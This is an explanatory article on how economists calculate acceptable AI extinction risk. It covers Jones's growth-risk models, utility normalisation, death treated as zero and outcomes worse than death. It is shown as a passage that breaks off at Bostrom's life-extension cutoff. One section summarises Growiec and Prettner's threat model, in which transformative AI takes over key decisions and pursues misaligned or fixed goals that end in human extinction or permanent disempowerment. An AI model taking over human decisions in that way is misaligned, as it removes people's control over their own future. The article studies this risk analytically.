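# Death as the Worst Outcome in Economic Models of AI Risk

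## How do economists calculate how much AI risk is worth taking?

Economists use growth-risk models to work out how much danger from artificial intelligence (AI) a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In these models, an imaginary planner who wants the highest total welfare chooses how much AI to use. More AI makes people richer but also brings some probability that everyone dies. The model calculates the largest probability of extinction that the extra growth can justify. Under standard assumptions, that probability can be as low as 2% or as high as one in three, depending mostly on a single parameter that describes how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer.

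The calculation also needs a value for the bad outcome. Economists call the value of an outcome to a person its utility, and they commonly set the utility of death to zero. In the models below, no outcome has a lower utility than death, and the models do not treat a future of mass suffering or permanent tyranny separately. The effect of this choice depends on the arithmetic, which two models by Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, illustrate well. Jones presented both in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and several later writers have built on them.

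### Utility and gambles

Economists compare risky options by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The sum is the option's expected utility, and a consistent chooser picks the option with the highest one.

Suppose a woman who spends $40,000 a year is offered a coin toss that will permanently change her spending. Heads doubles it to $80,000, and tails cuts it. The largest cut she would accept depends on how much she values each additional dollar. If every dollar meant the same to her, she could risk all $40,000, since she could gain as much as she could lose. Most people would refuse that bet, because the dollars that buy food and rent matter more than the ones that buy a second holiday. If her utility follows the logarithm of her spending, she breaks even when tails leaves her $20,000, because halving her spending lowers her utility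 by as much as doubling it raises it. A more cautious person might need tails to leave her $30,000.

The usual way to write down such attitudes is a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. "Relative" means that a person feels the same about gambling a given percentage of her spending whether she is rich or poor. With c for consumption (what a person spends on living in a year), the function is

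u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how cautious a person is. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses value. In the coin toss, γ = 1 is the logarithmic case. With γ = 2, the woman accepts the toss only if tails leaves her at least about $26,700, and with γ = 3, about $30,200. The constant ū matters only when death is a possible outcome, because it sets how far the value of life as a whole is above zero.

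Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. With γ = 2, for example, the formula becomes u(c) = ū − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility rises towards ū, which it would reach only if consumption were infinite. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling and rises slowly but without limit. Much of what follows depends on whether there is a ceiling.

### The price of a year of life

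To set ū, Jones needed evidence of how much people value being alive compared with spending more. He used the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American policymakers use about that figure. Jones (2025) pointed out in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that, by the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

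A 40-year-old with 40 years left and a life worth $10 million values each year at $250,000. Average consumption in the United States is around $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption, and Jones works with exactly 6. In the notation of the model this is the value of a year of life,

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

The numerator is the utility of living for a year. Dividing it by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts it into money, and dividing by c expresses the result as a multiple of annual consumption. If today's American consumption is set to 1, then v(1) = 6 implies that ū is 6 in the logarithmic case, 7 when γ = 2, and 6.5 when γ = 3.

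An average American life today has a utility of 6 under all three assumptions, with death set at zero. With logarithmic utility, a 55-fold increase in consumption raises that to 10. With γ = 2, the same increase raises it to 6.98, and it can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would be only a sixth better than life today. With γ = 3, infinite wealth would be a twelfth better.

The value of a year of life also rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. How fast it rises depends heavily on γ. In the logarithmic case, v(c) is 6 + log c. With γ = 2 it is 7c − 1, so it roughly doubles when consumption doubles, and with γ = 3 it grows with the square of consumption.

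### The first model: how long to leave the AI on

In Jones's simpler model, consumption grows at a rate g while AI runs, and each year of running it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run AI. After T years, consumption is c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is the starting level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If people survive, they face no further AI risk, and consumption stays at the higher level forever.

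Expected welfare is then the survival probability times the utility of the new consumption level, times the population N, divided by the discount rate ρ (rho), which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it lies in the future:

EU = e^(−δT) · N · u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ.

Suppose the planner considers running the AI slightly longer. The extra risk lowers expected welfare at the proportional rate δ. The extra consumption raises it at the rate g / v(c). While the gain exceeds the loss the AI should keep running, so the planner stops when

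v(c) = g / δ.

Under this rule, society runs the AI until a year of life has become so valuable that the next year's growth no longer outweighs the next year's danger. Population and the discount rate do not affect when to stop, since they scale the gains and the losses alike.

Jones tries a growth rate of g = 10% and an annual risk of δ = 1%. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He calls the risk figures "completely made up". With these values, g / δ is 10. At the start v(c) is 6, so a year of AI carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption. That is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, against a gain of 10%, so the planner switches the AI on. It stays on until v(c) reaches 10, and the total risk taken depends on how long that takes.

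With logarithmic utility, log c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. A 1% annual risk of extinction over those 40 years leaves a 67% chance of survival, so the planner accepts a 33% chance of human extinction. The gain in consumption is enormous compared with the roughly 18-fold rise in American output per person since 1870, but a one-in-three chance of extinction is still startlingly high.

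With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1 reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's level, so the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the planner runs the same technology for 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%, because the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption grows.

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g / δ falls to 5, below the threshold of 6, and the planner never turns the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. The planner therefore runs the AI for 40 years or not at all depending on whether an unknown probability is 1% or 2%. The growth assumption matters just as much, since the planner would also refuse at 5% growth and 1% risk. This is relevant because Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the great majority of the tasks that hold production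 back. He adds that the tasks not yet automated delay the large gains and may bring some of the dangers forward.

In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord derived a more general rule that underlies this model. Suppose a technology would permanently multiply everyone's utility by k if humanity survives its development. Developing it breaks even when the chance of survival is 1/k, whatever the discount rate, the size of future populations or the later pattern of extinction risk, so long as the decision doesn't change those. A technology that made life ten times better would therefore be worth up to a 90% chance of extinction, which Ord finds "a little disconcerting". He also notes that the choice is seldom between taking the gamble and giving up the technology forever, because people who worry about AI mostly want slower, more careful development, and even a slight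 reduction in risk could justify a long delay.

A planner with no third option will therefore tend to accept too much risk. Houlden (2024), in a summary and extension of *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, made a related correction to Jones's first model, in which the economy grows only while AI runs. When Houlden let the economy grow at an ordinary 2% a year without AI, the planner ran the AI for less time in most cases, and in some cases did not run it at all.

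### The second model: a single throw

Jones's second model asks a different question. Adopting AI brings a one-time probability of extinction, and after that the survivors live in a permanently different economy. The planner can only adopt or decline. Jones has since called this "the Oppenheimer Question", after the physicist who directed the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The output is a risk cutoff: the highest one-off probability of catastrophe at which the planner still adopts. The symbol p0 will stand for this cutoff when death is the worst thing that can happen. (Jones writes δ*, which is easy to confuse with the annual risk δ.)

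If welfare without AI is U₀ and welfare with a successful AI is U_AI, the planner adopts as long as (1 − p) · U_AI exceeds U₀. The other term in the sum, p times the utility of extinction, is zero and disappears. Rearranging gives

p0 = 1 − U₀ / U_AI.

This version has births, deaths and continuing growth. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The discount rate minus the birth rate is 1%. AI raises growth to 10% a year.

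When γ = 2, utility each year is a ceiling of 7 minus a shortfall, 1/c, that starts at 1 and shrinks as people get richer. The planner discounts utility at 2% a year (1% for time and births, 1% for mortality), so the ceiling has a present value of 7 / 0.02 = 350. Without AI, the shortfall shrinks by 2% a year, so its present value is 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 25, and U₀ = 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, the shortfall shrinks by 10% a year, so its present value is 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, and U_AI = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

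The cutoff is this low because growth can only remove the shortfall, which is just 25 out of 350. Ordinary 2% growth would already carry people much of the way to the ceiling. Jones also considers a singularity, in which growth is so explosive that consumption becomes infinite at once. This would remove the whole shortfall but raise the cutoff only to 7.1%.

The cutoffs for Jones's other cases, from the 2023 working paper, are these:

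| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, the cutoff for a singularity is 100%, because utility has no ceiling and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones calls this unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer γ above 1, as much of economics already does. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also find a divide at 1 in *The Economics of p(doom)*. When risk aversion is above 1, their planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI accelerates growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount depends more on growth.

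In the model, even people who are cautious about money accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. The third column of the table assumes that AI cures enough disease to halve the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. At γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Halving mortality lowers the planner's discount rate from 2% a year to 1.5%, because people are more likely to be alive to enjoy the future. This raises the ceiling term from 350 to 7 / 0.015, or 467. Faster growth only reduces the shortfall below the ceiling, whereas longer lives add to the years people spend near it. Welfare with AI comes to 458, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Almost all of this comes from the lower mortality. If growth stays at 2% and AI only halves mortality, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 26%.

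Jones explains that mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk because both change a person's chance of being alive. Someone who gains little from buying more can still want to live another hundred years. It makes no difference to her whether cancer or AI kills her, so she will accept more risk from AI in exchange for less risk from cancer.

Two assumptions help produce this result. The model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person. Jones checked that the conclusion did not depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles and then stops growing, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk in exchange for those longer lives. But that planner still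 adds up lives, so anyone who thinks welfare should not grow simply because more people are alive will find the cutoff too high.

The planner also treats the certain death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each individual's risk of death is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse because it also ends everything that would have come afterwards, and Jones grants that this intuition could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

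Giving more weight to the future through a lower discount rate can either reduce or increase the acceptable risk. With a singularity and γ = 2, a lower rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI leaves mortality unchanged, because there is more future to lose. When AI halves mortality, the lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because a planner who cares about distant generations also values the extra years they would live.

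Jones revised parts of this analysis before *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Houlden's April 2024 account already describes a second model that separates the rate at which individuals discount their own future from the rate at which society discounts later generations, a distinction missing from the 2023 paper. In slides summarizing the journal article, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), the tolerable risk is 33% for logarithmic utility, 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, and about 25% at γ = 3 when mortality halves. The figure for γ = 2 has probably come down from the working paper's 4.9%. As in the working paper, tolerance is high with logarithmic utility, very low at higher γ, and high again once AI extends life.

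Jones does not present any of these numbers as a forecast or a policy recommendation. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he argued that how much risk is taken depends on who decides. If the entrepreneurs who build AI are less averse to risk than the average person, they will take gambles that the average person would decline. Wealth also matters because extra consumption is worth more to the poor, so people in poor countries might reasonably accept risks that Americans would not.

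### Two kinds of future

Both models allow only two outcomes. Either people survive and are richer than they are now, perhaps with longer lives, or everyone dies and the planner assigns a value of zero. Jones calls the zero "a free normalization", meaning that he could have picked any other number for death and adjusted the rest to match. Whether it is really free is a separate question. The models also assume that no outcome is worse than death. This assumption, the death floor, comes from the list of outcomes rather than from the choice of scale.

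The utility function has no such floor. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility is zero when consumption is a seventh of today's American average, about $5,700 a year, and negative below that. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that and clearly prefer living to dying, so these thresholds are best read as a side effect of fitting the curve to American data. They don't affect the planner's choice, because consumption in Jones's models starts at the American average and only rises.

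Ord's version of the argument covers more than extinction, but it keeps the same lower limit. He suggests that one could represent other existential catastrophes by letting the wellbeing of the people who remain go to zero. A permanent tyranny over a miserable population would then have the same value in the calculation as extinction.

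## Is setting the utility of death to zero a harmless convention?

Setting the utility of death to zero is harmless in itself, because adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome leaves the cutoffs that Jones calculates unchanged. Changing the gap in utility between life and death does alter the cutoffs, and allowing outcomes worse than death can alter them too. The zero is not arbitrary when a planner compares worlds with different numbers of people.

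### What a change of scale leaves alone

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person chooses among gambles in a consistent way, her choices maximize expected utility for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degrees of different sizes, but if it warmed up twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit.

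Suppose a person's utility is 60 for life today, 100 for a future with successful AI, and 0 for death. A gamble on AI with a probability p of extinction has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 100, which equals 60 when p is 40%. She is therefore indifferent between life today and a gamble with a 60% chance of the better future and a 40% chance of death. The utility of 60 represents that preference, so shifting or rescaling all three utilities together would not change the 40%.

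With G for the good future, S for the status quo and D for death, the cutoff on any scale is

p = (G − S) / (G − D).

Adding the same number to all three utilities doesn't change either difference, and multiplying all three by a positive number cancels out. If she adds 100 to each, the cutoff is (200 − 160) / (200 − 100), still 40%. If she adds 100 only to the two outcomes in which she is alive, it becomes (200 − 160) / (200 − 0), or 20%. The gain from AI is still 40, but the gap between the good AI outcome and death has doubled, so the new utilities represent different preferences.

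Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, gives death an arbitrary utility M, then subtracts M from the utility of both living and dying. Death then has a utility of zero, and the utility of living becomes the difference in utility between being alive and being dead. Any such rescaling is acceptable if the same one applies to every state.

Ord's break-even survival chance of 1/k works only if death is set to zero, because "k times better" has to mean k times as far above extinction. On a scale where death is 100, life today is 160 and the good future is 200, the good future is only 1.25 times as good as life today. Applying the rule there would give a break-even survival chance of 80% instead of 60%, so the highest acceptable extinction risk would be 20% instead of 40%.

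Now suppose that AI might also produce a dystopia, which the same person places at −200. This number represents a further preference, that she would rather die than accept a gamble between the good future and the dystopia if the dystopia had more than a one-in-three chance. She can avoid negative numbers by adding 200 to everything, which puts the dystopia at 0, death at 200, life today at 260 and the good future at 300. The cutoff for extinction is then (300 − 260) / (300 − 200), which is still 40%.

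| | Death at zero | 100 added to everything | 100 added to living states only | Dystopia at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Life today | 60 | 160 | 160 | 260 |
| Death | 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Dystopia | −200 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Cutoff if failure means extinction | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Cutoff if failure means dystopia | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Other outcomes can therefore be worse than death whether its utility is set at zero or well above it. The death floor means that a person would never prefer death to any gamble among the futures in the model, however bad the odds. That may or may not be true of real people, and no rescaling can make it true. A modeller who recorded this person's dystopia as a kind of extinction would report a cutoff of 40% for a gamble that the person would refuse above 13%.

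### Why the utility function needs a constant

Jones calls the normalization free but immediately adds that if death has zero utility, life must have positive utility or nobody would prefer it. The plain CRRA function fails this condition whenever γ is above 1. With γ = 2, utility is −1/c, which is −1 at average American consumption (c = 1) and −0.1 at ten times that. Utility rises toward zero as consumption grows but never reaches it, so death has higher utility than any possible life.

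Dropping the constant from the utility function while keeping the utility of death at zero would break the model in which the planner decides once whether to adopt AI. With γ = 2, welfare is −25 without AI, −8.3 with AI if humanity survives, and 0 if AI causes extinction. If the probability of extinction is p, expected welfare from adopting AI is −8.3 × (1 − p), which increases with p. The planner would therefore adopt AI at any level of risk and would most prefer a version certain to kill everyone.

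Jones's constant ū prevents this by raising the utility of living above zero. Lowering the utility of death would work just as well. If the modeller keeps the plain function −1/c and sets the utility of death at −7 a year, extinction has a present value of −7 / 0.02 = −350, and the cutoff is (−8.3 + 25) / (−8.3 + 350), or 4.9%, the same as Jones gets with ū = 7 and death at zero. Only the gap in utility between living and dying affects the cutoff, and a modeller has to estimate its size from evidence. The cutoff would be 8.7% if a year of life were worth three years' consumption instead of six, and 2.6% if it were worth twelve.

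The constant in the utility function is easy to forget because most of economics doesn't need it. When people choose between spending now and saving for later, adding the same number to the utility of every year doesn't change their choice, since they will be alive either way. Hall and Jones (2007) explain in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* why questions of life and death are different. In their simplest model, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of a year, so a higher constant makes an additional year more valuable but leaves the value of an additional dollar unchanged. If the utility of a year is negative, a longer life is worse than a shorter one, and the usual method of finding the best mix of health care and other spending gives the wrong answer.

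The constant is also the source of their main result. Between 1950 and 2000, health care rose from 5.2% to 15.4% of American spending. Hall and Jones argue that people should want to spend a larger share on health as they get richer, because a third car adds little to a year of life while another year of life is as good as ever. Their model typically projects a share above 30% by the middle of this century. Many earlier papers left out the constant, so they had to assume a γ between 0 and 1, the range in which utility is positive without it.

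Dropping the constant from utility would make extinction practically certain in Jones's first model of AI risk. Without the constant, a year of life is worth 1 / (1 − γ) years' consumption at every income, and matching the American figure of six requires a γ of about 0.83. The planner in that model runs AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, so if the value stayed at six, the planner would never stop.

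### How bad is a collapse that scores zero?

Climate economists have to make the same choice when they model the end of civilization. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks*, model a climate collapse as a permanent fall to a fixed level of consumption. They set utility at that level to zero, "without loss of generality", by subtracting a constant from the utility function. This loses no generality because they subtract the same constant before and after the collapse.

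The level of consumption after the collapse matters a great deal. In their main case people are left with about $1,000 a year, 85% less than the initial world average of about $6,500. They also tried $500 and $10, and suggest that $10 could stand for human extinction. Utility after the collapse was zero in all three cases. Lowering consumption from $1,000 to $500 made little difference to the best climate policy. Lowering it to $10 made the best policy far more drastic, about as drastic as keeping it at $1,000 and making the pollution-related part of the risk a hundred times higher.

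Their utility function, with a γ of 2.1, explains why. Utility falls from its initial level by 0.8 if the collapse leaves people with $1,000 a year, by 1.8 if it leaves them $500, and by 144 if it leaves them $10. Expressed as the value of a year of life before the collapse, these losses are about 6, 14 and 1,100 years' consumption. The $1,000 collapse therefore happens to be about as bad, relative to the life people have now, as death is in Jones's American calibration. The $10 collapse is nearly two hundred times as bad, and people's spending on safety doesn't support a loss that large.

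The plain CRRA function can therefore mislead a modeller in opposite directions when γ is above 1. If the modeller gives extinction a utility of zero and adds no constant to the function, extinction ranks above any life. If the modeller instead treats extinction as consumption shrinking towards nothing, utility falls without limit, and hardly any risk of extinction is tolerable. Using a measured gap in utility between life and death avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't settle how to treat people who survive in terrible conditions.

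### Very poor people in Jones's model

Jones's utility function turns negative when consumption falls below about 14% of the American average for γ = 2 and 28% for γ = 3. In the logarithmic case, it turns negative only below 0.25% of the average, or about $100 a year, which is less than anyone could live on for long.

The function gives implausible values well above these thresholds. In a note to one of his figures, Jones mentions Rosen's point that a year of life can hardly be worth less than a year's consumption, because someone who loses the year loses the consumption too. Yet at fairly ordinary incomes, the function gives a year of life a value below a year's consumption.

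| γ | Life is worse than death below | A year of life is worth less than a year's consumption below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $270 |
| 2 | $5,700 | $11,400 |
| 3 | $11,100 | $19,200 |

Someone in the range between the two columns prefers life to death but should be willing to gamble her life on very poor terms. With γ = 2, a woman who lives on $8,000 a year has a utility of 2, which would rise to 4.5 if her consumption doubled. A coin toss between doubling her consumption and dying has an expected utility of 2.25, so according to the function she should take it. At the average American income, the same toss has an expected utility of 3.25, compared with 6 for refusing, so she should refuse. Hall and Jones, also citing Rosen, make the general point that at low enough consumption, mortality becomes "a good rather than a bad", because a person can gain by accepting a higher chance of death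 in return for higher consumption if she survives.

Hardly anyone who lives on $8,000 a year would take that bet. Raising the constant ū doesn't solve the problem. When γ = 2, ū would have to be above 40, instead of 7, for someone on $1,000 a year to prefer life to death. A year of average American life would then be worth at least $1.5 million, and a statistical life more than $60 million, about six times the figure that American policymakers use. The cutoff for AI with 10% growth would fall from 4.9% to about 0.8%. With γ = 2, the function cannot match both what Americans pay for safety and very poor people's preference for staying alive.

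Jones's planner never reaches the low end of the utility curve, but the curve's shape there matters to anyone who wants to use negative utility to represent a terrible future. The average American life has a utility of 6 whichever γ the modeller picks. If AI left everyone with $2,000 a year, the utility of life would be +3 in the logarithmic case, −13 with γ = 2 and −194 with γ = 3. Whether that future is better or worse than death therefore depends on γ, which economists normally choose to describe attitudes to financial risk.

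The utility function also depends only on consumption. If a government tortured its people but kept them fed, housed and supplied at American standards, their utility would still be 6, the same as an average American's today. Negative utility can represent destitution, though unreliably, but not pain, fear or captivity.

### People who are never born

Jones sets the utility of someone who dies to zero. In his models, extinction also means that later generations never exist, and the planner assigns zero to their missing lives too, which is a different use of the number.

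When a person thinks about her own death, only the difference in utility between living and dying matters. *How to value a person's life*, a lecture by the philosopher John Broome, makes the badness of a 1-in-10,000 risk of death exactly 1/10,000 of the badness of death. This holds wherever zero is set, because moving zero changes both utilities by the same amount. But someone who might never be born has a utility only in the world where she lives. A planner who adds a number to everyone's utility therefore changes only one side of the comparison, which is like adding 100 to the utility of living and leaving the utility of death unchanged.

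Suppose a planner who maximizes total utility must choose between a world of 10 billion people with a utility of 6 each and a world of 20 billion people with a utility of 4 each. Total utility is 60 billion in the smaller world and 80 billion in the larger, so the planner chooses the larger. If the planner first subtracts 3 from each person's utility, the totals become 30 billion and 20 billion, and the planner chooses the smaller. If both worlds had the same population, subtracting 3 from everyone would not change the ranking.

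The amount to subtract is therefore a moral question. Broome's neutral level is the welfare at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed a theory in which the planner subtracts such a level, which they call the critical level, from each person's lifetime utility before adding up. If the neutral level is zero, adding any life that is better than nothing improves the world, so a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can rank above a smaller, thriving one. Many people find this hard to accept, and a positive neutral level avoids it.

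A positive critical level also has awkward consequences. If the level is 3, a person whose life has a utility of 2 has a good life and no wish to die, but the planner would rather she had never been born. Adding ten such people counts as −10, while adding one miserable person with a utility of −5 counts as −8, so the planner would prefer to add the miserable person.

Subtracting a constant from the value of every lifetime changes the risk cutoff in Jones's argument about longer lives. His planner accepts up to a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans from 100 to 200 years, with births held constant. At a utility of 6 a year, a lifetime is worth 600 without AI and 1,200 with it. If the planner subtracts 300 from each lifetime, these become 300 and 900, and the cutoff rises to 1 − 300/900, or 67%. The additional century is still worth 600 to each person who gets it, but the planner now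 loses less if extinction prevents a life altogether.

The choice matters in climate models too. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* uses several welfare functions, which treat population size differently, to compare climate policies that change the chance of an early human extinction. The risk of extinction affects the preferred policy more than ordinary climate damage does, and a stronger preference for large populations usually leads to a more ambitious policy.

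The neutral level also affects whether a future can be worse than extinction. If we leave aside the deaths of people alive at the time, extinction counts as zero because it adds nobody. With a neutral level of 3, a world of 20 billion people, each with a utility of 2, counts as −20 billion, so the planner ranks it below extinction even though everyone in it would rather be alive than dead. In Jones's models, where the neutral level and the utility of death are both zero, a future can rank below extinction only if some people in it have lives worse than death.

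## Where do published AI models leave out outcomes worse than death?

Published models of AI risk leave out outcomes worse than death mainly by defining failure as either the death of everyone or a catastrophe whose survivors are given the same value as the dead. Some modellers also restrict consumption or the quality of life so that welfare cannot fall below zero. Even if failure always means extinction, the level of welfare they set as zero helps determine how much risk the planner accepts.

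### Permanent AI rule with the value of extinction

The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, defines a bad outcome unusually broadly. The paper is about transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. It counts as "doom" both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control of their future.

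For doom to happen in their model, transformative AI must arrive (probability p₁) and take over the most important decisions (p₂). Then one of two things must go wrong. The AI's goals may conflict with human interests from the start (p₃), or they may begin well but stay fixed when they turn out to be wrong (p₄). The total probability is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four probabilities is one half, doom has a probability of about 19%.

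Growiec and Prettner then ask how large p₃ can be before the planner would rather do without the AI. With W_A for welfare in a future of well-aligned AI and very fast growth, expected welfare after a takeover is

W = p₃ × 0 + (1 − p₃) × W_A.

The model assigns a value of zero to immediate extinction. The definition of doom also includes disempowerment, but the model has no separate term for it, so anyone who reads the result as a limit on p(doom) is valuing disempowerment the same as extinction.

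A value of zero for disempowerment could be too low or too high. People who had lost political control but lived in comfort would mostly prefer their lives to extinction, so zero is too low for them. If the AI kept people in misery, zero might be too high. Zero would be right on average only if these two errors cancelled out.

In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, γ (their θ) is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner then accepts a one-off risk of at most 0.28%. The table gives this as a probability of 0.0028 and the closing discussion gives it as 0.28%, so the "0.0028%" in one passage is an error. With the same growth and discounting, the planner accepts a risk of at most 45% under logarithmic utility and about one in 87,000 when γ is 2.

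### Subsistence as the zero point

Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the least a person needs to survive. Utility is zero when C is 1 and positive above it, and they assume that C never falls below 1. They call this restriction "essential" because they also assume that utility "drops to zero" at death. Without it, a hungry person would gain by dying, which is the problem that Jones's constant ū solves for Americans.

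They therefore explicitly assume that no life in the model is worse than death. Someone consuming just enough to survive has the same utility as a dead person, and everyone else has more. This is more plausible for poor people than Jones's calibration, in which life at $5,000 a year can be worse than death, but it makes the result depend on the consumption level chosen as subsistence.

A starting level of consumption about 47,000 times subsistence reproduces their results. That is close to an American's annual consumption in dollars, so the implied subsistence level seems to be about a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, utility today is 1.991 and can never exceed 2. Even infinite wealth would raise utility by less than half a percent, so the planner has almost nothing to gain from AI. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration.

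Raising the subsistence level and leaving everything else in the calculation alone gives these cutoffs:

| Subsistence level per year | Value of a year of life today, in years' consumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 430 | 0.28% |
| $100 | 41 | 2.8% |
| $1,000 | 12 | 9% |
| $2,900 | 6 | 16% |

The last row matches Jones's value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion should refuse AI unless it is almost completely safe, and they find that this holds for many values of γ, growth and the discount rate. The conclusion depends much more on the point where life becomes as bad as death. A planner with the same γ who accepts Jones's evidence on what Americans pay for safety would take a risk more than fifty times as high.

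The zero point also causes problems in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony. This variant of Jones's model keeps the utility of dying at zero but lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The planner then accepts a 52% risk of extinction, compared with 30% in Jones's version. At higher rates of population growth, the planner would accept any risk, because every additional person adds the same amount to welfare.

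To make the planner more cautious, harsimony replaced population with its logarithm, which lowered the acceptable risk to 36%. To simplify the algebra, harsimony also set today's population to 1, reasoning that shifting and scaling a utility function changes nothing, but the shift matters here because extinction stays at zero. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the planner values today's population no more than extinction and cares only about the people AI might add. A world with half of today's population would score −0.7 times the value of each life, making it worse than extinction even if everyone in it is thriving.

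The mistake stays hidden because population in the model only grows. If the planner counted people one by one, the logarithm of 8 billion would be 22.8, and doubling the population would raise it by only 3%, so the planner would have much less reason to gamble. A third version used a more risk-averse function of population and today's numbers, and the acceptable risk was 8%.

### Suffering as a chance of dying

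Growiec and Prettner do mention suffering. They describe five ways an AI takeover could fail, one of which is that rapid growth has side effects that build up over time. Their examples include pollution, bioweapons, the loss of purpose in an automated world, and "physical or mental suffering from living in a dystopian world".

In their equations, all these side effects raise the probability of extinction in each year. Welfare in any year is the utility of consumption multiplied by the probability that humanity is still alive. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption towards a ceiling. With the preferred settings, the planner accepts the AI only if that ceiling is below about one in 11,000 a year. In another, the risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, and the planner refuses AI altogether.

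As in Jones's models, utility depends only on consumption, so suffering itself never lowers it. A miserable population therefore counts as a prosperous one that is more likely to die out.

With γ = 1.5 and the other preferred settings, the planner accepts AI that is certain to kill everyone, as long as it does so at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3% discount rate, the years after that date carry only 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, which is why the figure matches the one-off cutoff. But the result would be the same whether those 196 years were abundant or dystopian, as long as consumption was the same.

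Growiec and Prettner also describe a failure that would leave survivors in very bad conditions. If the AI that runs the economy stops working, people who depend on it might fall back to primitive technology amid widespread violence. They say that this may or may not threaten humanity's existence. They do not calculate welfare in this outcome, though they suggest that the AI might shut itself down because it expects its own future utility to be negative.

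They list three limitations: they treat growth rates as fixed and given from outside the model, they use one parameter for both risk aversion and the willingness to shift consumption over time, and they ignore uncertainty about the discount rate. They also note that the total risk is higher than the one they study, because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. They do not discuss whether any failure could be worse than extinction.

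### Forty years or 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom arrived at a far higher cutoff in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who are already alive and asks whether superintelligence would lengthen their lives. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

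(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97%.

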